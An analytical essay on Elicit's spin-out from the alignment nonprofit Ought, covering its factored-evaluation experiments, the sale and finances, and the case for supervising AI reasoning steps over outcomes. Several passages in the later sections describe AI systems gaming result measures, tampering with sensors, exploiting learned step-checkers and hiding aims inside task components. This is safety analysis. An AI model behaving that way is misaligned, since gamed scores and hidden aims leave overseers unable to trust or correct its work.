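# Elicit's founders on the Latent Space podcast: Ought's spin-out in hindsight

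## What Ought studied before it had a product, 2017 to 2020

Elicit is an AI research assistant that finds scientific papers and pulls information out of them. It came out of Ought, a nonprofit lab in San Francisco that worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. In September 2023 Ought moved Elicit into a company. Its two leaders, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, looked back on the change in *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, a Latent Space podcast episode of 11 April 2024.

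Latent Space is a podcast for AI engineers, hosted by the investor Alessio Fanelli and the founder and writer known as swyx. They spend much of the hour on model costs, search and interfaces, but Fanelli also asked about the company's history, which he found "a bit counterintuitive". The founders had started by asking how anyone would align a very powerful model and had ended up building something for people to use, and he wanted to know what had led them there. Their answers are a first-hand account of an alignment lab changing course, though by then they had a company to promote. The transcript reads like uncorrected speech recognition, with "OTT" and "odd" for Ought, "illicit" for Elicit, and "TPT-2" for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

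Stuhlmüller chose a nonprofit after ruling out academia and a startup. After high school he had started a company, planning to get rich and then influence the course of AI, but it didn't make him rich. He then took a PhD in cognitive science at MIT and did a postdoc at Stanford. Academia seemed a bad place to build tools, because academics can't easily hire great engineers. A startup seemed too early, because nobody yet knew how to put reasoning into machines. He thought a research lab could work on that problem until the technology caught up. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave Ought $525,000 in May 2018. Its *Ought — General Support (2018)* describes a similar plan, which already included a possible turn towards applications. Ought would start with concepts and prototypes and then, depending on results, take a more "application-driven approach".

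Byun came from financial technology, where she had been Head of Growth at the lending company Upstart, according to Elicit's *Our team*. Since 2015 she had wanted to build an AI tool to help people work through overwhelming thoughts, and she saw the same idea in Ought's research. She and Stuhlmüller vetted each other in a shared document that grew to around 50 pages, and she joined as chief operating officer in June 2019. He calls her a co-founder because Ought and Elicit became very different from what he had started.

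### Judging someone who has read more than you

In *Delegating Open-Ended Cognitive Work*, a talk from June 2019, Stuhlmüller illustrated Ought's problem with the example of someone who wears glasses and is considering laser eye surgery. Many experts know more about the surgery than the patient does, but suppose they care only about the score the patient gives their answer. One expert says the risks outweigh the benefits, another says the operation pays for itself within ten years, and both answers sound fine to the patient. Waiting to see the outcome is slow, and the outcome would still need interpreting. The patient can't check the full reasoning either, because they lack the knowledge they went to an expert for. A machine-learning system that maximises a reward resembles these experts, and it may have been trained on far more text than the person grading it has read.

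The lab's proposed way out was factored cognition, which means splitting a complex thinking task into small parts, each done by someone or something that sees little of the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a hard question, plus 100 very fast copies of yourself who can take on tasks. Each copy has 100 copies of its own, and so on down. The question is which problems this tree of workers could solve. The idea is central to the alignment approach of Paul Christiano, a researcher who also gave Ought money. If people can do good thinking in small explicit pieces, a machine can learn to imitate the pieces, and scaling up means running many more of them.

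People can test on each other whether hard thinking still works when it is split up like this. In 2019 Ought more or less had to use people in place of AI systems, because it judged the machine learning of the day unable to do open-ended reasoning. Its own side projects with GPT-2 support that judgment, including one where a system that split up multi-step web questions got about 30% of them right. Byun recalls nagging Stuhlmüller for wasting his time on a toy, though she now says he was right. She says in the interview that the lab in effect gave its participants context windows, or limits on how much text each could read. One person read everything, and another, who had read much less, had to evaluate that person's work.

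### Early trials with people

The trials began later than Stuhlmüller suggests in the interview, where he speaks of running them in 2017. As of July 2018, Ought had run only informal tests with a single user (Ought, 2018). By its December 2018 progress update, the lab had run about 100 participant-hours, split evenly between two formats.

In one format, groups of seven to ten people, many from AI labs, mostly answered SAT reading questions by passing subquestions to each other, usually with 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours. The other format was a relay in which each player spent ten minutes on a programming puzzle and then handed it to a stranger. Players made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved 4. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, the organisers' later write-up, found the method less efficient than one person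 working alone. Ben Goldhaber, who ran the relay, commented there that he didn't think there was much to conclude, since the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software might each explain the failures. Ought had described all of this work as exploratory, and it is hard to draw firm conclusions from it.

In March 2019 the lab switched from asking people to produce an answer in pieces to asking them to judge a finished answer in pieces, which it called factored evaluation. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. If some expert or model can already produce good answers, rebuilding that ability out of small parts is wasteful. Splitting up any interesting task had also led to enormous trees of subtasks. Finally, a method that ranks answers can be used to train a machine, while a demonstration alone doesn't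 define how bad an almost-correct answer is.

The 2019 version was a game about album reviews from the music site Pitchfork. The judge could read at most 650 characters of a review. Two experts had read all of it, one honest and one trying to deceive the judge, and neither could lie about quotations. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to a new judge who chose between another pair of competing answers. The trees of questions still became unmanageable. One ran for over two months and involved 42 subquestions and 22 people without reaching an answer. Ought wrote that it had not yet shown that the approach worked reliably.

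### The film-review experiment

The next design was much smaller. In January 2020, William Saunders and colleagues at Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. In that study, the judges rated pieces of a ready-made argument without asking any questions.

An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert was at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then built a "claim tree" to support the claim, even if it was false. A depth-0 tree was the bare claim, a depth-1 tree added quotations from the review directly under it, and a depth-2 tree had subclaims under the claim and quotations under each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to rebut the steps. Each judge then saw one step without the others and estimated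 the probability either that a subclaim was true given its quotations or that the main claim was true if all its subclaims were. The analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones.

Ought combined the judges' ratings into one verdict with a weakest-link rule, which counted a claim as true only if every step passed. For each step, the analysts compared a low or middling percentile of the ratings with a threshold. Suppose four judges rate a step at 10, 20, 30 and 40%. The 25th percentile is 17.5%, three quarters of the way from the lowest rating to the next. If the threshold is 50%, the step fails and the whole claim counts as false, however convincing the other steps are.

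This rule is good at catching bad arguments with a single faulty step, but it also often rejects good ones, especially long ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a true claim rests on four steps and judges pass each step 85% of the time, independently of the rest. The probability that all four pass is 0.85⁴, or about 52%, so the method rejects nearly half of such claims. (The real depth-2 trees averaged 4.2 steps.) Ought accepted this tradeoff because it prioritized precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, over recall, the share of true claims that are accepted.

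| Tree depth | Percentile of ratings | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Judges who saw only the bare claim performed at chance, as expected, with a median rating of 50% for true and false claims alike. In the best depth-2 result, 10 of the 11 claims that passed were true. But the analysts chose the settings in the top three rows after seeing the data, to maximize recall while keeping precision above 80%. With the other depth-2 settings, accuracy drops to 0.59 or 0.55, compared with 0.51 for calling every claim false.

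The best result came from using the 1st percentile of the judges' ratings, a strange setting because, with seven or eight judges per step, it is very nearly the lowest rating anyone gave. The most sceptical judge could effectively veto a step. This fits the raw ratings, in which Ought found that judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe whatever they read. Because the number of judges varied, steps with more judges also had more chances to fail.

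A bigger problem for the theory, I'd have thought anyone would say, is the comparison between depths 1 and 2.

In a depth-1 tree, one judge sees the claim and the quotations for and against it, and the reasoning isn't divided into steps. If factored evaluation helps, depth-2 trees should do clearly better. Ought wrote that its results don't show whether the two differ significantly, even though some depth-2 judges had more text to read. So the experiment gives some evidence that quotations help a judge who hasn't read the review, but very little evidence that splitting an argument into steps helps.

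### Why the judges got it wrong

Ought examined the errors tree by tree, using the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold, and lists nine false claims that got through (its precision figure for that setting implies eight). In eight of the nine, judges failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim said that a film features a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which is clear from the whole review because one of them is a college graduate. But the clues are scattered across perhaps 5,000 characters of text, and a rebuttal had room for only 200.

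Other steps were too complicated. In one tree, the claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's *political* statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but the reviewer was pleased by the film's artistic take on history. The flaw was in the inference, and rebuttals could contain only quotations, so no rebuttal could expose it.

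Twelve true claims failed. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of these failures, and Ought thought better quality control would help. Indirect evidence played a part in six and looks harder to fix. A reviewer can make it clear that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence, for example by spending a paragraph on a character's small humiliations. Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases. They might, but under a weakest-link rule larger trees also give a true claim more places to fail, so the individual judgments would first have to become much more reliable.

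Ought reported other weaknesses in the experiment. Its employees, who knew the experiment's purpose, wrote both the claims and the trees, and they picked claims that suited depth-2 trees. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree, though Ought tried to avoid this and excluded people who said it had affected them.

Almost none of this comes up on the podcast. Byun describes the set-up, in which one person has read everything and another must judge the work, and then the lesson the founders drew, which was to break complex tasks into small steps so that AI systems are easier to train and their work is easier to evaluate. She doesn't mention how much the judges disagreed or how far the accuracy depended on the settings, so a listener could easily come away thinking that the experiments had shown the lesson to be right. Stuhlmüller was more guarded in a June 2026 interview, The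 Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, where he said it was still an open question how much to check an AI system's outputs and how much to check its process.

In June 2019 he had hoped for "relatively conclusive evidence", on limited sets of questions, within about a year. Owain Evans, a researcher who worked on the film-review experiment, announced its results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020). A reader, Wei Dai, later commented there that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about. Ought had stopped running experiments of this kind and gone on to build a product.

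## From research group to company, 2020 to 2023

When Fanelli asked on Latent Space what had made them turn to a product, Stuhlmüller said their approach was in many ways still the same. He described their work as building scaffolding, meaning ordinary software that decides which calls to make to a language model, in what order and with what checks. He said the lab could have run its early experiments on language models instead of people if the models had been good enough.

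Byun said that a product made no sense in the early years, but that both founders are "product people at heart". Researchers who only publish have to rely on others to turn their work into a product, she said, and building one themselves seemed a more direct way to affect people's lives.

Both answers are plausible, but they leave out how the research had gone. Ought had been more forthcoming two years earlier.

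### The case Ought made in 2022

On 9 August 2022 Ought, a team of ten, took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers worry about AI risk. One reader asked why its approach was better than working "straight on alignment". Without claiming that it was, Ought replied that it thought different teams should try different things and that its own agenda suited a product unusually well. The agenda relied on reasoning steps that people endorse, which are hard to study without people who care about good reasoning and have hard problems to use it on. The team also liked building things and got faster feedback that way.

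Ought also said in its reply that choosing a task for its earlier experiments had felt about as hard as choosing the method. The lab could have split up reasoning about essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, Ought often couldn't tell whether the method was wrong or the task was a poor test of it, and its findings "seemed brittle". A product removes much of this difficulty because users bring the tasks. Ought added that alignment research has to get from theory to practice at some point, and that some groups should develop the two together, especially if powerful AI might arrive soon.

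This explains the change better than either founder did on the podcast, and less flatteringly. It also qualifies Stuhlmüller's claim of continuity, because the idea of splitting up tasks survived but the way of testing it changed a lot. The film-review study had at least measured accuracy. When a forum reader asked how Ought could tell whether Elicit was useful, Ought cited user numbers, reports from users that they saved one or two hours a week, and growth by word of mouth. It said a formal evaluation, such as a randomised trial, would probably come "at some point".

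Ought also hoped that other developers would copy Elicit. It wrote that the field already knew a good deal about what to avoid but lacked safety attractors, its term for approaches that are safer than the usual ones and can compete with them. Ought wanted Elicit to be an "existence proof" that such an approach works for some complex tasks, so that others would adopt it "because it's in their self-interest, not because it's safe".

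For that plan to work, Elicit would have to be not just popular but better than a single large model trained on the same job, and outsiders would have to see that splitting up the work was the reason. The plan also weakens Byun's contrast between research and product. A product acts directly on its users, but Elicit's contribution to alignment still depended on someone else adopting the method.

Ought listed two risks of doing research and product together. One was overusing its favourite tool, splitting up tasks, where it wasn't needed, though Ought thought this was probably fine if it corrected course quickly. The other was serving two audiences, because an impressive research demonstration may not be useful to anyone yet and the feature users want most may teach nothing new about alignment. Sometimes the best fix for a product problem is just a bigger model. Ought said that the combination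 had been good for it on balance but took active management, and that it would have a "harder time making good choices here if we were a for-profit". Thirteen months later, Elicit was a for-profit company.

### Objections from the forum

The most persistent questioner first asked why Ought thought its work wouldn't "kill us all", since many people in the field fear a system that can plan through vague, complicated problems. Ought's answer was to supervise the steps a system takes. The questioner then raised misuse, since a tool for good reasoning could help somebody plan military robots. Ought replied that any tool can be used outside its main purpose, but is usually less useful there than a tool made for the job, and that it could monitor and restrict how people used Elicit. Ought considered misuse easier to address than alignment because misuse resembles problems that people already deal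 with. The questioner asked whether Ought would think twice about the product if monitoring were impossible, and got no reply in the thread.

Another reader worried about confirmation bias, since better search also makes it easier to find support for what you already believe. Ought distinguished people who end up with one-sided evidence by accident from people who want it. To help the first group, Elicit searched for papers with different conclusions and didn't rank papers higher for having been cited. Ought admitted that Elicit might give people who wanted one-sided evidence a slight advantage for the time being. It expected other search tools to catch up, and better tools to make misleading arguments easier to expose.

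A reader asked whether speeding up technology is good in general, and whether Elicit would speed up research towards artificial general intelligence. Nobody from Ought answered. Ought came closest to answering elsewhere in the thread, when someone asked if it believed it wasn't advancing AI capabilities. It said only that its case for alignment didn't depend on Elicit merely giving advice.

This is a serious gap, because a tool that makes researchers faster will make AI researchers faster too. When Elicit announced its funding in September 2023, it listed OpenAI among the companies whose researchers used the tool. Ought could have argued that Elicit helps careful work more than it helps the race to build stronger models, and its reply about misuse suggests how that argument might go, but it didn't make the argument in the thread.

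### From forecasts to literature reviews

Byun says in the interview that at the start of 2021 the team decided to build a product. But she also says that the first version of Elicit was a forecasting assistant, meant for questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan, and that the team worked on it for a while before OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020. So product work probably began within months of the film-review results. The 2021 date fits better as the date the team decided to build a general research assistant.

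The founders had first considered literature review but dropped it because they expected many others to build tools for it. Their plan in forecasting was to help people turn vague beliefs into probability distributions. Ought also wrote Ergo, an open-source Python library for combining forecasts from models with people's own judgments. After a few months the team concluded that forecasters struggled with the research and reasoning behind a good forecast, rather than with probabilities. In 2022 Ought gave the same reason for having stopped work on Ergo.

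GPT-3 made a broader assistant possible because it could handle many kinds of text task. The team sat with researchers and tried out workflows for labelling data, finding experts and asking better research questions. Meanwhile people were signing up through a landing page that explained almost nothing, and a form asked them why. They overwhelmingly wanted help with literature review. Byun didn't want to work on it ("That sounds so hard"), but Stuhlmüller thought it was the right kind of problem even if they didn't know what they were doing. In August 2022 Ought wrote that it had spent the past year building Elicit for broad reviews of empirical research, so the shift to literature review dates to about mid-2021.

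Stuhlmüller built the first version in a weekend. A user could ask how creatine affects cognition and get back a list of claims loosely connected to papers, many of them irrelevant. It probably used the search engine at Semantic Scholar, a free database of academic papers, rather than its own. The team printed out bad results and stuck them on the wall to feel "the constant shame of having such a bad product".

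Byun was afraid of getting lost in academic questions, so she set a rule that the team launch a feature every week and double its users every month. If that failed, they would at least find out quickly. swyx wondered how anyone arrives at such a target, particularly at a nonprofit, and Byun didn't really explain the number.

Over the period with published figures, growth was fast but well short of the target of doubling every month. Ought reported about 10,000 monthly users in August 2022, out of more than 45,000 who had tried Elicit. By September 2023 the company reported over 200,000. That means the number doubled roughly every three months, while monthly doubling would have taken it past 200,000 before the end of 2022. The weekly features also can't explain all of the growth, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made many people curious about tools like this.

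### How the sale worked

Ought sold Elicit and continued to exist. A podcast listener could easily think that Ought had instead changed its legal form, because swyx tells the founders that "you turned into like a B Corp" and they don't correct him.

Ought's leadership changed before the sale to Elicit. Owen Cotton-Barratt joined the board in May 2023, according to ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, a collection of the nonprofit's tax filings. In August Stuhlmüller stepped down as chief executive, and Owain Evans, already a director, replaced him. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and Paul Christiano made up the board that approved the sale. In September Ought announced that it had sold its intellectual property to the new company, that most of its staff had moved there, and that it now held equity in Elicit.

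American law forbids a charity to transfer its assets to insiders for less than they are worth, and the people running the charity were going to run the buyer. This explains the precautions the board described: none of the three directors had a conflict of interest in the new company, nonprofit lawyers advised them, and an independent valuer valued the intellectual property. The board gave neither the price nor the size of the stake. ProPublica's summary for that year doesn't include them either, and lists zero under sales of assets.

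The board's statement omits a limit on the board's independence. Ought's tax return for the year to February 2023, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Ought Inc*, names Stuhlmüller as the nonprofit's sole member. A member of a nonprofit corporation is a bit like a shareholder with votes but no claim on profits. Only he could elect directors or vote on a sale of substantially all the assets. According to the return for the year to February 2020, also at Civic Intelligence, the arrangement was much the same, and he could also remove directors.

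Unless Ought changed its rules before the sale, the directors who negotiated for the nonprofit owed their seats to a founder of the company they were negotiating with. That isn't evidence of a bad deal. Ought's conflict-of-interest policy required the board to examine the terms and decide without the interested person present. Christiano had given Ought his own money and Evans had worked there, so both had reasons to protect its interests. But outsiders can't check whether the price was fair.

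The board said it sold because Elicit could raise money and grow as a company, which it thought was the best way to pursue Ought's mission. It also considered the sale prudent for Ought on narrow financial grounds, given the value of the stake. The board expected Ought to do very little for the next few years, but said it might resume activities if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors.

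### Who paid, before and after

Ought's commercial plans had been much more modest in 2022. When a forum reader asked how Elicit would support itself, Ought said it was experimenting with donations from users and might launch more commercial spin-off products, such as a service that would let organisations run Elicit on their own documents.

Until then, donors had paid for nearly everything. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, Ought had received $5 million from the Future Fund, over $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $800,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. These grants total nearly $9 million. Some of the money was for research. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* records a grant of $1,593,333 and cites Ought's work on factored cognition as relevant to AI risk.

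| Year to February | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.75M | $1.18M | $3.84M |
| 2021 | $1.78M | $1.17M | $4.43M |
| 2022 | $0.80M | $1.56M | $3.77M |
| 2023 | $5.06M | $3.12M | $5.71M |
| 2024 | $2.16M | $2.41M | $1.96M |
| 2025 | $8.19M | $0.04M | $10.10M |

Ought's costs doubled in the year before the spin-out. It spent $1.13 million on information technology, more than a third of the total, while its return for the year to February 2020 listed nothing under that heading. Much of this money presumably went on running models for a growing number of users. The Future Fund had collapsed in November 2022 along with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. Neither founder mentions any of this on the podcast, but the rising costs of a free product and the loss of a large donor would have been good reasons to look for investors.

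The investors put in $9 million, about as much as the donors had given by mid-2022. Fifty Years, a fund for science-heavy start-ups, led the round, and the individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Thomas Ebeling, a former chief executive of Novartis. Stuhlmüller recalls that many venture capitalists had doubts. They told him that researchers have no money and asked why he didn't build a legal assistant instead. He answered that research and development is a huge part of the economy, and that finding things out sooner, or avoiding a controlled trial that goes nowhere, is worth a lot. That argument shows that such a tool would be worth paying for, but not that researchers' employers would pay for it.

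Latent Space offers some early evidence that they would: "Just four months after launch, Elicit crossed $1M ARR". ARR, or annual recurring revenue, is what current subscriptions would bring in over a year, so $1 million means about $83,000 a month. Fanelli shortens this to "a million in revenue", but four months at that rate would bring in only a third of a million.

Neither Latent Space nor the founders say which launch they mean. It can't be Elicit's first launch, since Elicit had thousands of users by 2022. The most likely candidate is the new version released with the September 2023 funding announcement, which would put the milestone around January 2024. They could also mean the start of paid plans, which may have come earlier. Ought's fees for services rose from $4,000 in the year to February 2023 to $795,267 the following year, but ProPublica's summary doesn't itemise them.

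In the year of the spin-out, Ought's net assets fell by $3.75 million, though it spent only $0.25 million more than it took in. The other $3.5 million could be money that went to the company, a grant that Ought returned or an accounting correction, but the published totals don't show which. In the year to February 2025, Ought spent $43,510, less than one salary, yet recorded $8.19 million in revenue. A gain on its Elicit stake or a large donation could explain the revenue. Ought still exists as a charity, and its mission statement in Charity Navigator's *Ought Inc* still describes it as "currently building Elicit".

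### "Not that eventful"

Byun says on the podcast that it was "really not that eventful" to change to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. Ought had been shipping every week even as a nonprofit. His description seems true for the people doing the work, since most of them moved together and kept building the same product, and the team of ten had grown only to twelve by April 2024.

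The spin-out ended Ought's work as a lab. In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023) announced a $358,000 grant for general support and described Ought as both building Elicit and doing research to make the case for supervising AI systems' reasoning. Less than three months later, the board expected minimal operations, and the budget that followed was too small for much research. Any further work on supervising reasoning would have to happen inside the company or somewhere else. The interview doesn't cover this, the sale or the stake, and the hosts didn't ask about them.

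Byun also says that the mission and the company's success are "very intertwined". Elicit will be "opinionated" about how it makes money, but she sees little conflict, because it won't make any if it doesn't help people discover the truth. That is true only to the extent that customers can tell when Elicit has helped them. Ought started from the worry that people often can't tell, like the patient considering eye surgery. Researchers can check more easily, because they can open the cited paper and Elicit points them to the relevant passage. But someone who runs a question over hundreds of papers to save time isn't going to check them all.

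In 2022, Ought described a conflict between what users want and what teaches people something about alignment. That conflict would remain even if accuracy and revenue went together perfectly, because a truthful, profitable product can still teach nothing about alignment. A donor-funded lab could build a less useful feature because of what it might learn. The company's directors may do that too, but its stated mission is to scale up good reasoning, and its customers are paying for literature reviews.

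## Supervising steps instead of results: the safety argument and its critics

The founders carried over from Ought the safety idea of process supervision, which means training or checking an AI system on the steps it takes. Outcome supervision uses only final results. Byun told Latent Space that Elicit's team asks what steps an expert would take, breaks them down as finely as it can, and trains AI systems to do each one robustly, rather than giving a model a lot of data and hoping it produces science.

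The founders gave two reasons for supervising steps instead of results. The first is that errors become easy to locate. If Elicit gets from 200 million papers to an answer in known steps, Stuhlmüller said, its engineers can tell which step broke. If they put everything into one large model and a new version stops finding the right passage, "you're kind of at a loss". The second is that people could still check the work of models that surpass them. Byun wants models to "earn their right to the expertise" by catching up with novices and then with experts. If models surpass experts, people will still need to audit or spot-check their work, and she thinks an explicit process will let them.

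The first claim is ordinary good engineering. The second is much bigger, and Stuhlmüller and Byun's April 2022 essay, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, makes the fullest argument for it.

Byun and Stuhlmüller wrote in 2022 that their essay contained "almost no new ideas" and that credit for any new ones went mainly to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, a researcher at DeepMind. Byun later claimed more credit for Ought on the podcast, saying it had "really pioneered this idea". Ought did help to spread the idea, and researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI cited the essay when they tested the idea.

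### The argument of April 2022

Stuhlmüller and Byun place AI systems on a spectrum. At the outcome end, training adjusts all the parts of a system together to improve one final score. At the process end, people split the task into parts that make sense on their own and supervise each part directly. Separate parts alone don't put a system at the process end. DeepMind trained all the networks in MuZero, its program that plays Go, chess and shogi, jointly for reward, so the network that seems to model how the game unfolds need not contain anything a person would recognise as a model of the game.

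Most systems, including Elicit, fall between supervising steps and supervising results. Stuhlmüller said on the podcast that his team wrote down what makes a good summary of an abstract, then used a model trained on those rules to fine-tune a summariser. Summarising is one supervised step in a longer process, but the training for that step relied on grades for finished summaries.

The essay's main example is someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or hurt them. They clarify the question, search for papers, and check whether each study covers people like them, is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and has a low enough risk of bias. They discard studies that fail any check and summarise the rest. If nothing is left, they relax the question and search again.

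Suppose the answer is that iron helps, and the reader doubts it. They can look through the checks and might find that a trial on anaemic patients passed as covering "people like me", although the reader isn't anaemic. They can then fix that check and rerun the rest. A model trained end to end from questions to answers would give them only the answer. But if the search missed the one large trial that found harm, every visible step may look fine. Missing evidence was also what most often fooled the judges in Ought's film-review experiment.

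The essay argues that supervising steps makes AI usable on tasks whose results arrive too late to train on, such as forecasts over decades, policy decisions and alignment research. It also argues that outcome supervision favours tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations. Ought didn't want AI to get good at those first.

The other benefit is that there is no result measure to game. A measure can only capture whether things *seem* good, and a capable enough optimiser will eventually corrupt an institution or tamper with a sensor if that is the easiest way to a high score. If people understand what each part is for and why it works, nothing pushes the parts towards such tricks. The essay puts this argument under the heading "safety by construction", but the claim there is weaker, that "we may be able to avoid this failure mode".

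Stuhlmüller and Byun then ask which kind of system will win. They call both kinds attractors because a system of either kind tends to stay that way. A system is pulled towards outcomes when a team starts with meaningful parts, then tunes everything to raise an overall score. As the score rises, the parts stop meaning anything on their own.

The pull towards process is more elaborate. When one part of an advanced system proposes a change that would raise some score but make the system less modular, another part rejects it because each component must keep a clear role. The founders admit that this pull is weaker, since it works only within a single system and requires a fairly sharp distinction between clear and unclear roles. They also concede that machine learning has a history of "outcomes winning". In vision and language, end-to-end training had replaced structured systems, and nobody knew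 how to make the structured ones competitive again.

### Objections and replies

Ivan Vendrov, commenting under *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, doubted that modular systems stay easier to understand as they grow. He argued that he could probably predict a trained system's failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of hand-written code, provided he knew what result the system was trained for and in what environment. People might therefore do more good by spending their limited attention on specifying the result. One reply, implied by the founders' argument, is that a reviewer can check one component without understanding the whole system. Such a check can find faults inside a component, but not faults in how components interact.

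Vendrov also asked why anyone running a system would keep the rule about clear roles under strong pressure to optimise end to end. Another reader replied that a system tuned only for a score may fail in unfamiliar conditions, which its owners would have their own reasons to care about. Vendrov suggested that modularity could prevail by being cheaper, because one general vision network can serve many different robots. Something like this has happened with language models, which thousands of products now share. But these models are themselves enormous and trained end to end, so sharing them provides little of the transparency that Ought wanted.

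The alignment researcher John Wentworth raised another objection in 2022, arguing that hard problems may not split into small parts. The poor results of Ought's relay experiment are consistent with this. In *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* (February 2024), Elicit answers by proposing to split up the checking where splitting up the work fails. Byun described a similar shift on the podcast, saying that the team had moved its focus from breaking down tasks to breaking down evaluation because models could now read whole papers.

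That is a sensible retreat, but it returns to factored evaluation, which Ought had not shown to work. Stuhlmüller seems to have been unsure about it. Posting on the EA Forum as stuhlmueller, he asked whether the negative results on debate, a related method in which two sides argue before a judge, came from supervising with little context or from design choices that could be changed.

Finally, the parts may themselves be misaligned. Dividing a task into steps is no protection if the model doing one of them has its own aims. In the essay, Ought proposed keeping the parts small. A model can hide most when it has extensive knowledge that people can't follow, so Ought wanted to limit both the computation inside each part and the unreadable information passed between parts. The founders said this would lower the risk but not remove it. The proposal is less convincing now, because much of the progress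 since 2022 has come from large models that reason at length before they answer.

### Two experiments in mathematics

People use "process supervision" for at least three practices: rewarding a model's steps during training, setting the steps in advance with scaffolding, and inspecting the steps of finished work. Elicit's pitch on the podcast relies mostly on scaffolding and inspection. The best-known experiments concern training rewards and inspection, which are easy to confuse.

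Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, tested models on grade-school problems. Some models learned only from whether their final answers were right, while others learned to imitate solutions written by people. The team also trained checkers, models that score solutions, using either final answers or people's marks on each step. A checker can pick the best of 96 attempts or supply the reward for more training.

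The researchers counted wrong answers and measured what share of correctly answered problems had a solution with at least one faulty step. One model correctly calculated that someone uses 12 face masks every two days, but its solution included the statement "there are 2 days in a day".

| How the model learned | How the team picked a solution | Wrong answers | Bad reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
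| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Answer-trained checker | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Answer-trained checker | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Step-trained checker | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reward from answer-trained checker | Answer-trained checker | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from step-trained checker | Step-trained checker | 12.9% | 3.8% |

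Rewarding answers alone produced nearly as many right answers with far less labelling, but much more of the reasoning behind them was bad, which supports Ought's argument. The comparison between checkers supports it less, because training a checker on step labels made little difference, and the differences in the last rows are well within the disagreement between human raters.

The answer-trained checker had apparently learned to judge steps anyway. It agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with its own answer-based training labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspected that spotting a bad step is easier than working out the answer. They warned that this might not hold outside mathematics, because bad behaviour elsewhere can help a system get a good rating.

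Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues ran a bigger test at OpenAI with harder competition problems (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The checker trained on these labels scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so ten steps at 95% each give about 60%. Choosing from up to 1,860 attempts per problem, it picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, clearly beating both an answer-trained checker and majority vote. On 234 questions from newer exams, which also covered physics and chemistry, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the answer-trained checker. Training on steps also worked better in a smaller comparison that used identical training data, with labels from the large checker instead of people.

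The team concluded that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) added that the method "directly trains the model" to reason in ways people endorse. In the experiment, however, Lightman and colleagues trained only the checker on step labels and deliberately didn't use it to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their result is good evidence that checking steps helps to choose among finished solutions, but it doesn't show what happens when a model is trained to score well with the checker.

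OpenAI's result is also weaker support for Ought's wider programme than it looks. The labellers knew the correct final answers, and the team mostly gave them convincing solutions with wrong answers. DeepMind's annotators had full reference solutions. Both studies therefore relied on known results, which a thirty-year forecast lacks. OpenAI's checker also reads the whole solution up to the step it is judging, so the study doesn't test whether judges who see only a fragment can assess it.

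### The turn to checkable answers

The next big advance in reasoning came from outcome supervision. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded only for correct final answers and for a simple output format. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they judged results or steps, because it had found that models learn to exploit them in long training runs, and because retraining them is expensive.

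This is a problem for the essay's second benefit. A learned judge of steps is also a measure, and a model can game it by writing steps that only look correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as one reason R1 did not use step rewards. It also suggests that such rewards would have kept the model from learning to go back and correct itself.

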